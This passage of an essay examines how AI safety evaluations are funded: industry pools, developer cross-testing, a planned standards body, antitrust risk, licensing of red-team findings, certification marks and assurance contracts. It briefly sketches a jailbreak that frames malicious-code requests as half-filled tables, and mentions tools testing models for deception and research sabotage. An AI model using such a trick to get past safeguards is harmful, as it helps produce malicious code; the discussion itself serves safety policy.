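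The fund pays for expensive evaluation materials that developers could share. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and micrographs. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field can use the test. Another grant produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which await a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous. The Forum does not describe payment into the fund as a condition of access to either the test or the prompts.

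The fund is not really a club, because only four developers and some donors paid for it, but any developer's safety team can benefit, including those at Amazon and Meta. This is roughly what one would expect from a small group in which a few members gain enough to pay for everybody. The fund got useful tests built. However, even if the four companies had supplied all the money for the two rounds, each would have paid only about $1.2 million a year over two years. The Forum does not publish how much came from the companies and how much from donors, so a donor cannot find out whether a gift added to the developers' spending or replaced it.

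### Barter between two developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged safety testing without paying each other, a simpler arrangement than a club. Each ran its own tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed for the purpose, and both published their findings that August.

Barter avoids several problems of a pool. The two companies did not have to agree on what a finding was worth or appoint someone to collect fees. Each also gained information it could not easily have bought, since a rival's unpublished tests come from people with different blind spots. Each company can also credibly threaten to stop cooperating. Suppose a round of testing costs each company $200,000 and the report it receives is worth $500,000. A company that did a careless job would save up to $200,000 once, but it would lose a net gain of $300,000 in every later round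 if the other stopped cooperating. The other company would save its own testing costs by stopping, whereas the payers in a pool give up revenue each time they turn away a latecomer.

Agreements between pairs of developers to test each other's systems work less well for a whole industry. Six developers would need 15 such agreements and 30 sets of tests, whereas one shared suite would need six runs. A small developer with no good tests has nothing to offer. Companies that expect to test each other again may also be reluctant to publish harsh findings, although a rival has more commercial reason than a paid evaluator to look hard for faults. Such exchanges are probably best used as a check on shared suites.

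### Defending models against copying

The Forum may also give members a purely commercial benefit by helping them protect their models from being copied. *Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers object when outsiders use it to copy a model without permission. The Forum published a brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, in February 2026. That April, news reports described members sharing information about attempts to copy their models.

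Pooling usage data helps because a copier can spread its questions across developers. If it sends a million questions to each of three developers, each may see what looks like one heavy customer, but comparing patterns of use could reveal a single campaign. All three have a reason to cooperate in stopping it, because a competitor outside the club with a cheap copy of one company's model takes customers from the others as well.

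Defence against model copying is a joint product of the kind that kept chipmakers in SEMATECH, and it may hold the Forum together when enthusiasm for safety fades. But the companies trying to copy frontier models may include some of the developers whose safety work most needs improving, and a club that exists partly to defend against them will find it harder to send them warnings. Members also have to be careful how they use the shared information, because an agreement to refuse a competitor begins to look like a boycott, whereas each member deciding on its own whether to close a suspicious account resembles ordinary fraud prevention.

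### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want a stronger body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September 2026 that it was working with the other two on this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing that month.

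The plan takes as its model FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The fullest public description is a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Authority would:

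- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- certify auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some testing, but some members thought it had too few resources to do what frontier models now need. This is the plan's most important choice for how evaluations are paid for. If the Authority only wrote standards, it would create demand for tests but leave others to build them. If it also ran tests, it could collect dues from developers and commission new test items every year, but it would then be examining the companies that control its budget.

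Membership was also undecided in September. The Authority would decide which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, were expected to fall outside the first round, but a sufficiently capable model could bring its developer in later. The Authority's enforcement powers were not settled either, and the comparison with FINRA is weakest here. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the American public to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels loses its business, while a developer expelled by the Authority would lose only a certificate.

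The companies originally wanted federal backing. 李 describes a draft executive order for a public-private body, which stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The companies hoped to launch the Authority in late 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No launch appears to have been reported by early December.

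One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. The Forum's small budget somewhat supports that criticism. But the Forum can only ask its members to share what they know, while a body with agreed rules could at least announce that a developer had broken them.

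Unlike this plan, the Open Secure AI Alliance has a broad membership, which spreads the cost of common tools over more companies and makes it harder for a few leaders to write rules that suit themselves. But having more members also makes secrets harder to keep. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before it is fixed, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 6% with six members and 63% with a hundred. A wide alliance is therefore better suited to tools and standards that can be published, while a small one is better suited to findings that must stay secret.

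### Competition law

Competing companies that meet privately to discuss their products risk legal trouble, whatever their motives. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and three times their damages. The alleged harm is to people who pay for subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026).

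The complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that developers would need a narrow waiver from competition law for certain safety conversations. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The consumers don't claim that the safety worries are fake, but they argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the law might forbid what they were doing. If courts accepted this argument, a developer that asked whether it could lawfully cooperate might be worse off than one that never asked.

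Under American antitrust law, an agreement among developers to share safety evaluation is much less risky than an agreement to slow development. The risk depends on what rivals learn about one another through the agreement and what it stops them from doing. The ratings here reflect an interpretation of the law, not court rulings.

| Subject of the agreement | Effect on competition | Likely legal risk |
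|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak or an attacker's methods | Tells rivals little about products or prices | Low |
| Building a test suite and splitting its cost | May replace some separate testing | Low, if members may still run their own tests |
| Results for an unreleased model | Shows rivals how far a competitor has got | Moderate |
| Waiting to release a model until it passes a shared test | Limits each member's choice of when to sell | High without careful limits |
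| How fast to train new models | Removes competition over quality | High |

The economics of joint research gives some reason to be suspicious even of the second row. When rivals learn little from each other's research, those that set their research spending together tend to spend less. A pool whose members also promised to do no testing outside it could reduce safety work while appearing to organise it. Leaving members free to do more testing on their own removes most of this danger.

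US law already makes some room for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later widened, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms to competition, and partners that notify the authorities within 90 days of signing their agreement generally face actual rather than triple damages. A venture to build tests seems close to what Congress had in mind. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Forum's experience supports this view, as its members have exchanged findings since 2025 through procedures designed to comply with competition law.

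Some politicians want a clearer antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, proposed one in July 2026 for developers that share information about threats. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of defence legislation. The companies have asked for a much broader one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their requests to Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration accuses the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

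*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects competition-law specialists' answers to its questions about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of them opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that courts may not be allowed to offset lost competition with safety benefits at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineers' society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids endangered the public.

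A Justice Department review letter would be enough to reassure a developer that fears a government lawsuit. It would not stop private plaintiffs, who can sue whatever the Department intends and who have brought the suits so far. This is the best argument for a statute that protects only the sharing of findings and threats. Such a statute would cover the first row of the table and perhaps the second, which is most of what a club for shared evaluation needs. If it also permitted a joint slowdown, it would probably lose the support of the many people who accept sharing but distrust a slowdown.

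### Smaller and open-weight developers

The suspicion that large developers are protecting themselves applies to the standards as well as the exemption. Mills reports that some critics think the leading companies' safety proposals are partly meant to strengthen their position against smaller rivals. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Standards Authority will become an entry barrier and that open-weight developers in particular will have little say in its rules.

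Part of this complaint is about cost. A requirement that costs $2 million a year to meet is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 4% for one that earns $50 million. The Authority could reply that it means to assess only frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. Whether that protects small developers depends on who defines "frontier" and how often they update the definition, because matching a given frontier model gets much cheaper over time. Sharing the tests under a common standard helps a small developer, which might run a finished suite for $50,000 instead of writing its own for $2 million.

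For open-weight developers, the design of the rules may matter more than the price. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use the model, close a suspicious account or fix every copy after someone finds a jailbreak. Monitoring for misuse, one of the Forum's nine permitted uses, is therefore of little help to such a developer, and a warning about a jailbreak comes too late for copies already downloaded. Companies that run their models on their own servers could easily write rules that treat these controls as the normal way to be safe. An open-weight developer would then fail to meet the rules because it releases its weights, even if its model were too weak to cause serious harm.

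The large companies also have a serious argument against exempting developers who publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, so these developers have more reason than anyone to test thoroughly before release. This argument supports a rule about the harm a model could do after people remove its safeguards, but it does not support requiring a particular kind of monitoring.

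The objection therefore applies much more strongly to rules than to shared findings. Receiving a jailbreak from the Forum does a small developer no harm, but it can lose its market if three larger competitors decide which tests it must pass and which auditors may certify the result. The Authority could reduce that danger by giving developers outside the founding group a vote on its thresholds, publishing draft standards for comment as the Forum did with its jailbreak scale, and letting developers meet a safety requirement in any way that an independent test can confirm. It would also need to let small developers use the tests before they had to pass them.

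## Licences and certification marks

A club's rules bind only its members. To charge a developer outside the club, the owner of a test suite or a red-team finding needs a legal right that the developer would infringe by using the work without permission. A *licence* is that permission, given for a fee or on conditions. The owner can withhold permission only for uses the right covers, and the rights available for safety work have large gaps.

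Copyright covers the wording of test items and the code of test software, but American copyright law expressly excludes ideas, methods and discoveries. A contract can cover a method or a discovery, but it binds only those who sign it. Trade secret law also binds some people who have not signed a contract, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the secret. It does not prevent independent discovery, and its protection ends once the secret is public.

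### One finding under three kinds of protection

Suppose a tester discovers that when a request for malicious code is formatted as a half-filled table, a model will write code it would normally refuse to write. The tester writes an eight-page report with 40 sample prompts and a short program that generates more, and sells it to one developer under a confidentiality agreement. A rival developer then hears about the trick.

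Copyright stops the rival from copying the report, the program and probably the longer prompts, but the rival could make its own half-filled tables in an afternoon. The confidentiality agreement doesn't bind the rival. If one of the buyer's employees gave the trick away, the tester can sue the buyer. Trade secrecy law may also let the tester sue the rival, if the rival knew or should have known that the employee had no right to tell. But the tester would have to show that the rival neither found the trick in its own testing nor worked it out when the buyer's next model began refusing half-filled tables.

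| Protection | What it covers here | What a rival may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The report's wording, the program, probably the longer prompts | Use the trick with new prompts and new code |
| Contract | Whatever the buyer agreed not to disclose | Use the trick if it learns of it from someone else |
| Trade secrecy | The trick itself, while it stays secret | Find it independently or infer it from the repair; use it freely once it is public |

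Real contracts have the same limits. The product-testing company UL Solutions (2023) forbids manufacturers from sharing its inspection requirements, but the ban does not cover anything already public. The Frontier Model Forum's restrictions on the use of shared reports bind only its members.

A patent can cover a method, but the patent office publishes the method and usually takes years to grant the patent. By then, developers will have replaced the affected models. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, doubted that any law could make information fully ownable. He gives the example of someone discovering that a certain metal resists high heat. A second inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and a patent law that made such people pay would have to be unimaginably complex. Similarly, a rival that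 hears about half-filled tables will try half-filled lists and spreadsheets.

### Selling a finding that the buyer has not seen

These gaps lead to Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer cannot value information before seeing it and need not pay afterwards. If the seller could keep control over its use, the buyer could look at the information first and pay only to use it. Without that control, Arrow expected buyers to bid based on the average past value of similar information.

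Developers who cannot inspect a red-team finding before buying it will pay at most the average value of such findings, which discourages good work. Suppose half of all findings are worth $200,000 to a developer and the other half are worth nothing. The developer will pay at most $100,000 for a finding it has not seen. A tester whose careful method reliably produces valuable findings for $150,000 each will not do the work, although each finding would be worth more than it cost.

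Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant, and that its real doubts are whether the seller is capable of having found it and will disclose it reliably. That seems right for red-team findings. A developer can tell that a method for extracting malicious code from its newest model matters without reading the method, so the tester's problem is to prove that it has one.

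A sealed summary gives the result without the method, for instance that a trick works on the developer's newest model in nine attempts out of ten. The developer has to trust that figure. A live demonstration would avoid this, but it would send the prompts through the developer's own servers, where its staff could read them. A neutral laboratory could instead run the demonstration from an ordinary customer account, where the prompts would be hard to pick out among millions of others. Even a summary reveals something useful, because a developer that knows an easy trick exists will look harder for it.

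A tester with a good record can offer less proof. If developers confirmed its last ten findings, they have reason to pay for the eleventh before seeing it. This favours established testers over newcomers, who may have to give away their first findings to build a record. Subscriptions also help, because a developer that buys twenty findings a year gets roughly average value across them, so basing its bid on the average does little harm. But a tester that has already been paid may work less hard, so the developer must be willing to cancel.

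The simplest remedy is to pay on confirmation, as software companies do with bug bounties. The developer publishes a price for each kind of weakness and pays if it can reproduce the one a tester discloses. This fixes the price before either side knows what the tester will find. The developer could still deny that the report qualifies, so the tester needs an independent judge or confidence that the developer wants testers to keep reporting.

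Several developers could share a bounty. If five of them each promised $40,000 for a weakness that affects at least three of their models, a tester would earn $200,000 and all five would receive the report. Promising payment in advance deals with Arrow's paradox but not with free riding, since a sixth developer can wait and learn from the visible repairs. Arrow saw an advantage in such leaks for the same reason that Samuelson doubted whether anyone should charge for goods that cost nothing to share, which is that a fee excludes people who could benefit. If a fee keeps a red-team finding from a developer, for example, the developer can't use it to repair its model.

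### Tools that developers give away

Software is easier to license than a finding, because copyright covers the code and a customer can try a sample. Yet developers have released important safety tools under *open-source licences*, which let anyone use, change and share a program without paying. Permissive licences require little more than an acknowledgement, while *copyleft* licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to release its code on the same terms.

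Copyleft makes *dual licensing* possible. The owner offers a program free under copyleft terms and sells a second licence to companies that want to keep their changes private. The database company MySQL made money this way. Dual licensing would raise little from AI developers' safety teams, because copyleft duties generally begin when a company distributes the program, and a developer that uses it to test its own models does not distribute it. The developer could change the free version in private without buying the second licence. An owner could instead charge for all commercial use, but then a developer might switch to a free library such as Inspect or write its own program.

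Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. One AI model, the auditor, plays users and tools in conversations with the model under test. A second, the judge, scores the transcripts for signs of deception, sycophancy or willingness to help with harmful requests. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian now works on it with the red team of Britain's AI Security Institute.

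Anthropic's other open-source tool, Bloom, is used to examine one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri is used to look for many. The latest version of Petri includes Bloom. The version of Bloom for Petri is published on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, under JJ Allaire's account, which is also used to publish Inspect. Much of the upkeep of these tools therefore seems to depend on a small group of people outside the AI developers.

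Anthropic benefits most clearly from other organisations adopting Petri. It reports that the British institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so when a government tests Claude with it, the company can anticipate the result and compare it with its own. Anthropic says it gave up control of Petri so that people across the industry would see the tool's results as neutral. A developer that sold licences to its own test tool would find it harder to convince them of its neutrality.

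Anthropic also gets improvements that others pay for. Inspect's record suggests these can become large, since UK AISI's list of add-ons includes work by Meridian, the research organisation Transluce and individual programmers. Anthropic plausibly benefits in recruiting too, though this is harder to document. Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme, and a researcher who already knows the tool would need less training if Anthropic hired them.

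The benefits do not guarantee that anyone will maintain the code. On the donation site Manifund, a programmer who had added features to Inspect asked for another $10,000 to continue the work for a month. Meridian had based two of its packages on this programmer's work. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, also has a Manifund page, which lists the British and American government institutes and METR among the collection's users.

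None of these tools charges for a licence, and no prominent safety tool released by a developer appears to cover its maintenance costs through licence fees. Those costs are small, however. A full-time programmer at $10,000 a month costs $120,000 a year, or $24,000 each if five developers share the cost. Any one developer might pay the whole amount for its own convenience, so exclusion is probably less necessary for funding tools than for funding new test items.

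### A name that only approved products may carry

The owner of a certification mark can publish the whole test and still charge for use of the mark. The owner can keep charging for as long as it uses and polices the mark. Publishing the test can make the mark more valuable, since customers can find out what it means.

Certification marks suit safety work better than most forms of exclusion because a developer that does not pay can still use the published method to make its model safer. It loses only the right to advertise the result. A certifier of AI models would still have to keep its official test items secret so that they do not end up in training data.

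American trademark law also limits how the owner of a certification mark can use it against rivals. A court can cancel the mark if the owner sells the kind of product it certifies, fails to control who uses the mark, or discriminates by refusing to certify a product that meets the standard. A developer therefore cannot own the mark that certifies its own models. A separate body that several developers fund could own one. That body could not refuse to certify a competitor's model that passed, but it could still write a standard that suited its founders.

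A certifier's income depends on customers' trust in its name. Suppose 20 models a year apply for a mark worth $1 million to each applicant, and testing a model costs $300,000. A certifier that charged the full $1 million would have $14 million a year left for writing new test items. But a competing certifier that reused old items could charge little more than $300,000. If customers could not tell the two marks apart, the first certifier would lose its applicants and the money for new items.

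### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known American certifier, began with insurers' money. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers, urged them to have equipment tested before it went on sale, but they refused. Insurers of the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, worried about miles of untried wiring behind jute and plaster walls, then brought him in to inspect it. The next year he opened a laboratory with backing from insurers and some manufacturers. According to its authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the laboratory completed 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

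Testing one lamp reveals little about the thousandth off the production line, so in 1906 Merrill added a label service. The laboratory tested a sample, a council of outside experts reviewed the findings, and an inspector with a handbook written for that product visited the factory to check its products. The manufacturer could then put labels on its goods. Label output rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

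The laboratory separated its finances from the insurers' national board in 1917 and relied on manufacturers' fees. By then Merrill was complaining about press notices that said the insurers made large annual contributions, which he thought the published accounts would contradict. Fees had probably been covering most of the cost already. The laboratory still took more than twenty years to become financially independent of the insurers, and an AI certifier might also need an outside funder at the start.

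According to the same history, the laboratory's first report, in 1894, found that a brand of asbestos paper was fireproof but did not insulate. The laboratory's later work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, but inhaling the material turned out to be deadly. The tests had covered fire safety, and nobody was testing for lung disease. An AI mark would likewise cover only the dangers its authors thought to include.

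UL Solutions, which now owns the mark, still earns most of its money from this combination of testing and follow-up, according to its own revenue figures.

| Service | 2025 revenue, $ million |
|---|---|
| Testing for certification | 851 |
| Ongoing certification: inspections, audits, labels | 1,006 |
| Other testing and services | 911 |
| Software | 285 |
| Total | 3,053 |

UL Solutions earns 18% more from manufacturers keeping its mark than from the tests they must first pass to get it. Its *UL Mark Certification Service FAQs* describes a quarterly fee that covers year-round use of the mark and factory inspections. Makers of some products, such as life jackets and roofing, also pay according to how much they produce. Under the service terms of UL Solutions (2024), a manufacturer accepts the fees by using the mark, letting an inspector in or making a payment, whichever comes first. The label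 terms of UL (2014) forbid clients to produce labels with its name without written approval.

Enforcing a certification mark takes constant work. UL Solutions watches for infringing marks worldwide, registers with customs agencies, sends letters to counterfeiters and files lawsuits, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The company has about 120 registered trademarks in the United States and only about 27 patents, which fits a business that depends more on its name than on its methods.

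UL Solutions' income also depends on rules that other people make, and it lists any cut in required inspections, tests or certifications among the risks to its business. It spreads its costs over more than 80,000 customers, who pay less than $40,000 a year each on average. A mark for frontier models might have a dozen customers, and each would have to pay far more.

Some of the profit can fund shared safety work. UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit that develops safety standards, controls most of the votes in UL Solutions. UL Solutions (2026) reports a dividend of 13 cents a share for the last quarter of 2025, which brought the non-profit about $16 million if it holds all 123.8 million of the company's Class B shares. An AI certifier could have a similar owner, with a charter that commits the dividends to new test items.

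UL's inspectors check that a factory is still making the product the laboratory tested. AI models need such follow-up at least as much, because a developer can change a model overnight. A certificate would have to name the model's version, and each substantial update would require a new test and a new fee.

### Who buys AI certificates

Frontier developers already pay for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, though it is of limited use for financing evaluations. The standard, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions and respond to problems. Private firms audit the companies. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM among the certificate holders. Corporate customers want evidence that an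 outsider has examined how a supplier manages AI.

An ISO 42001 auditor examines a company's AI management system and need not test a model for dangerous abilities. Linford & Co's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, an auditing firm's account of the process, states that certification does not endorse any particular AI system. It describes a two-stage audit followed by yearly checks over a three-year cycle. The fees pay for auditors' hours, so even a popular certificate of this kind may leave no money for new test items.

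UL's own AI certificate covers products that contain AI. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March 2026, for an energy management system from Qcells and a platform for running buildings from Omniconn. Both companies gave ordinary reasons for buying a UL mark. Qcells said the certificate offered a credible way to expand into data centres, and Omniconn said it would give customers more confidence.

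AIUC-1 comes closest to Merrill's original arrangement because it combines certification with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for *agents*, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It has more than 50 requirements, and AIUC retests certified agents every quarter. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs wanted to reassure corporate customers and obtain insurance for its agents. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require particular precautions.

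| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Some buyers | Main reason for buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Corporate customers want outside evidence |
| UL 3115 | A product that contains AI | Qcells, Omniconn | Confidence in automated control of energy and buildings |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that its seller selects | ElevenLabs | Corporate sales and insurance |

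All these buyers sell to businesses, whose purchasing departments ask for certificates. Those customers worry about leaked data, bad advice and agents that act without authorisation. They have less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the harm would mostly fall on other people. A mark that relied on customer demand alone would probably fund tests of reliability long before tests of catastrophic risk.

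### When the certified company pays

A certifier funded by applicants' fees has a reason to please them. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under AIUC-1, the seller of an agent chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance.

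AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. How much this discourages lenient certification depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose certifying a doubtful agent earns AIUC $50,000 and adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, leniency costs it $100,000 on average, more than it earns. If other insurers carry 90% of the risk, leniency costs AIUC only $10,000 on average and is profitable.

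If true, the accusations against Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, show how badly a scheme can go wrong. Delve helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor describes a supplier's security controls. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that anonymous former customers allege that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denies wrongdoing. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the reports and that it supplied only standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve's AWS Marketplace listing also offers help with ISO 42001.

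Developers can gain from shopping around even if every auditor is honest. If each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and the errors are independent, a developer that submits an unsafe model to five auditors and shows customers only the best result has a 41% chance of a pass.

A scheme could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself and publishing every application, including those that fail or are withdrawn. It could also define what an applicant must submit, so that a developer cannot have only its safest model certified and then advertise the certificate as covering all its models. Paying auditors from a common pool would further reduce their dependence on particular clients.

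Underwriters Laboratories adopted some useful rules early. Manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, and about half failed. The laboratory refused to act as a consulting engineer for products that failed, so it could not profit from advising on how to fix them. Its review councils included many insurers, who would lose money if a bad product caused fires, and the laboratory barred members with a personal or business interest in the result. But it circulated only favourable results to its branches and subscribing insurers, so they would not have learned from its bulletins which products had failed.

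Someone also has to check the certifier. In 1995 Underwriters Laboratories applied to OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, to renew its recognition as a testing laboratory for workplace equipment. Its application included a statement of independence and described its follow-up inspections. ISO/IEC 42001 has a companion standard for the firms that audit against it, and in January 2026 Britain's national accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor, and AIUC itself approves the auditors. Besides reviewing paperwork, whoever oversees an AI mark could occasionally submit a model with a known fault to see whether the auditor finds it.

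A scheme's rules bind only the certifiers that use its mark. A developer that dislikes the rules can buy a more lenient mark from someone else, or do without one. The strict scheme can keep its customers only if insurers, large buyers or regulators refuse to accept the lenient mark.

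## Levies, compulsory audits and public funds

Besides refusing to accept a lenient mark, regulators could order developers to buy audits, or collect money from every developer and spend it on shared tests. Neither step would exclude anyone from the tests. Developers could also fund open tests themselves if each promised to pay only when enough others did.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

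Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, starts with a town that has to build a six-foot dike before a flood. A resident may stay at home for fear that too few neighbours will help, leaving the dike too low and the work wasted. Or the resident may expect enough neighbours to build it without them, and choose to free ride. An *assurance contract* addresses the fear of wasted work, because nobody has to contribute unless enough people agree to. It addresses free riding only if it requires every resident to agree, so that a single refusal stops the dike.

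Such a contract can still fail if residents expect others to refuse. A resident who expects two neighbours to refuse gains nothing by signing, and may not bother. With 25 residents, there are more than 33 million combinations of signing and refusing in which nobody gains by changing their own answer, and the dike is built in only one of them.

Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a payment to signers if too few people sign. The organiser announces a price *S*, a required number of signers *K* and a bonus *F*. If at least *K* people sign, each signer pays *S* and the organiser supplies the good. If fewer sign, the organiser pays *F* to each signer.

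Suppose a foundation offers this contract to the five developers in the illustrative example. All five must sign, the price is $19.8 million each, and the bonus is $100,000. If the contract fails, the developers go back to spending $19 million between them. A developer deciding whether to sign would then end up this far ahead, in millions of dollars:

| | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
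|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 72.3 | 56.2 |
| **Refuse** | 56.1 | 56.1 |

Signing is better for the developer in both columns, so it does not have to guess what its rivals will do. The foundation pays nothing if all five sign and at most $400,000 if one refuses. In the same example, an ordinary grant of $10 million would not have increased total spending.

Laboratory results are encouraging. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that refund bonuses work in experiments. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which the bonuses increased the provision of public goods. In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas paid the bonus only to early contributors, and more fundraising campaigns reached their targets.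 Rewarding early commitment might suit developers, each of which would rather sign after its rivals. Tabarrok invented the mechanism and helped run some of the tests, so independent replication would be useful.

### Why a few known payers help

An organiser facing a crowd cannot require everybody to sign, because somebody always refuses. It has to set the required number of signers, *K*, lower, which lets people decline in the hope that enough others will sign. Tabarrok finds that when each person's value for the good is private and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1, the best contract requires about half of the people to sign and succeeds about half the time.

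In that model, the organiser's expected income depends on the chance that exactly *K* people sign, because only then would any one signer's refusal have stopped the project. With 100 people, that chance is about 8%, and Tabarrok's formula gives an expected income of about $2 from a good worth $50 to the group, or 4% of its value. With five people, the expected income is about 19% of the good's value. If the organiser knew what the good was worth to each of the five, it could charge each person slightly less than that, require all five signatures and raise almost the full value.

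Knowing who the payers are matters even more than having few of them. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts would raise little money in practice, mainly because it is hard to identify people who value a good highly. Frontier developers are easy to identify, and an organiser can roughly estimate how much each values testing from what it already spends.

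The contract can fail when a partly funded good is still worth having, a weakness the table does not show. Tabarrok limits the analysis to goods that are useless below a certain size, such as a dike under six feet, or goods whose best size an outsider can estimate. A test suite with four-fifths of the money is still a good suite, so if one developer refused, the other four would again prefer to go ahead without it. A developer that foresees this will refuse, unless the signers have bound themselves not to make a second deal.

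Conditional pledges therefore work best for projects that are worth little half-finished, such as a secure laboratory for biological tests or a human baseline study that needs a minimum number of experts. They work less well for upkeep, since the organiser would have to gather every signature again each year.

### Understating the benefit

Tabarrok's contract doesn't stop a developer from understating what the tests are worth to it. Tabarrok focuses on getting people to contribute and sets aside the problem of finding out what they want. Samuelson thought that problem made private supply unworkable, because each person has a selfish interest in pretending to want the good less than they do.

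The organiser has to guard against underreporting through the way it sets the price. If the five developers split $99 million in proportion to the value each reports, one that reports half its true value pays $11 million instead of $19.8 million, and the other four pay $22 million each. If the organiser instead uses a published formula based on revenue or training computation, and refuses to negotiate, a developer gains nothing by underreporting.

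A developer can still bluff by threatening to refuse unless its price falls, and the threat is strong because the contract needs every signature. A formula can also charge a developer more than the tests are worth to it. The small sixth developer from the earlier example values the full suite at $9.2 million, so it would refuse an equal share of $16.5 million without bluffing, and its refusal would stop the project. An organiser would do better to require signatures from only the five large developers and let the small one use the tests free.

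### Compulsory customers

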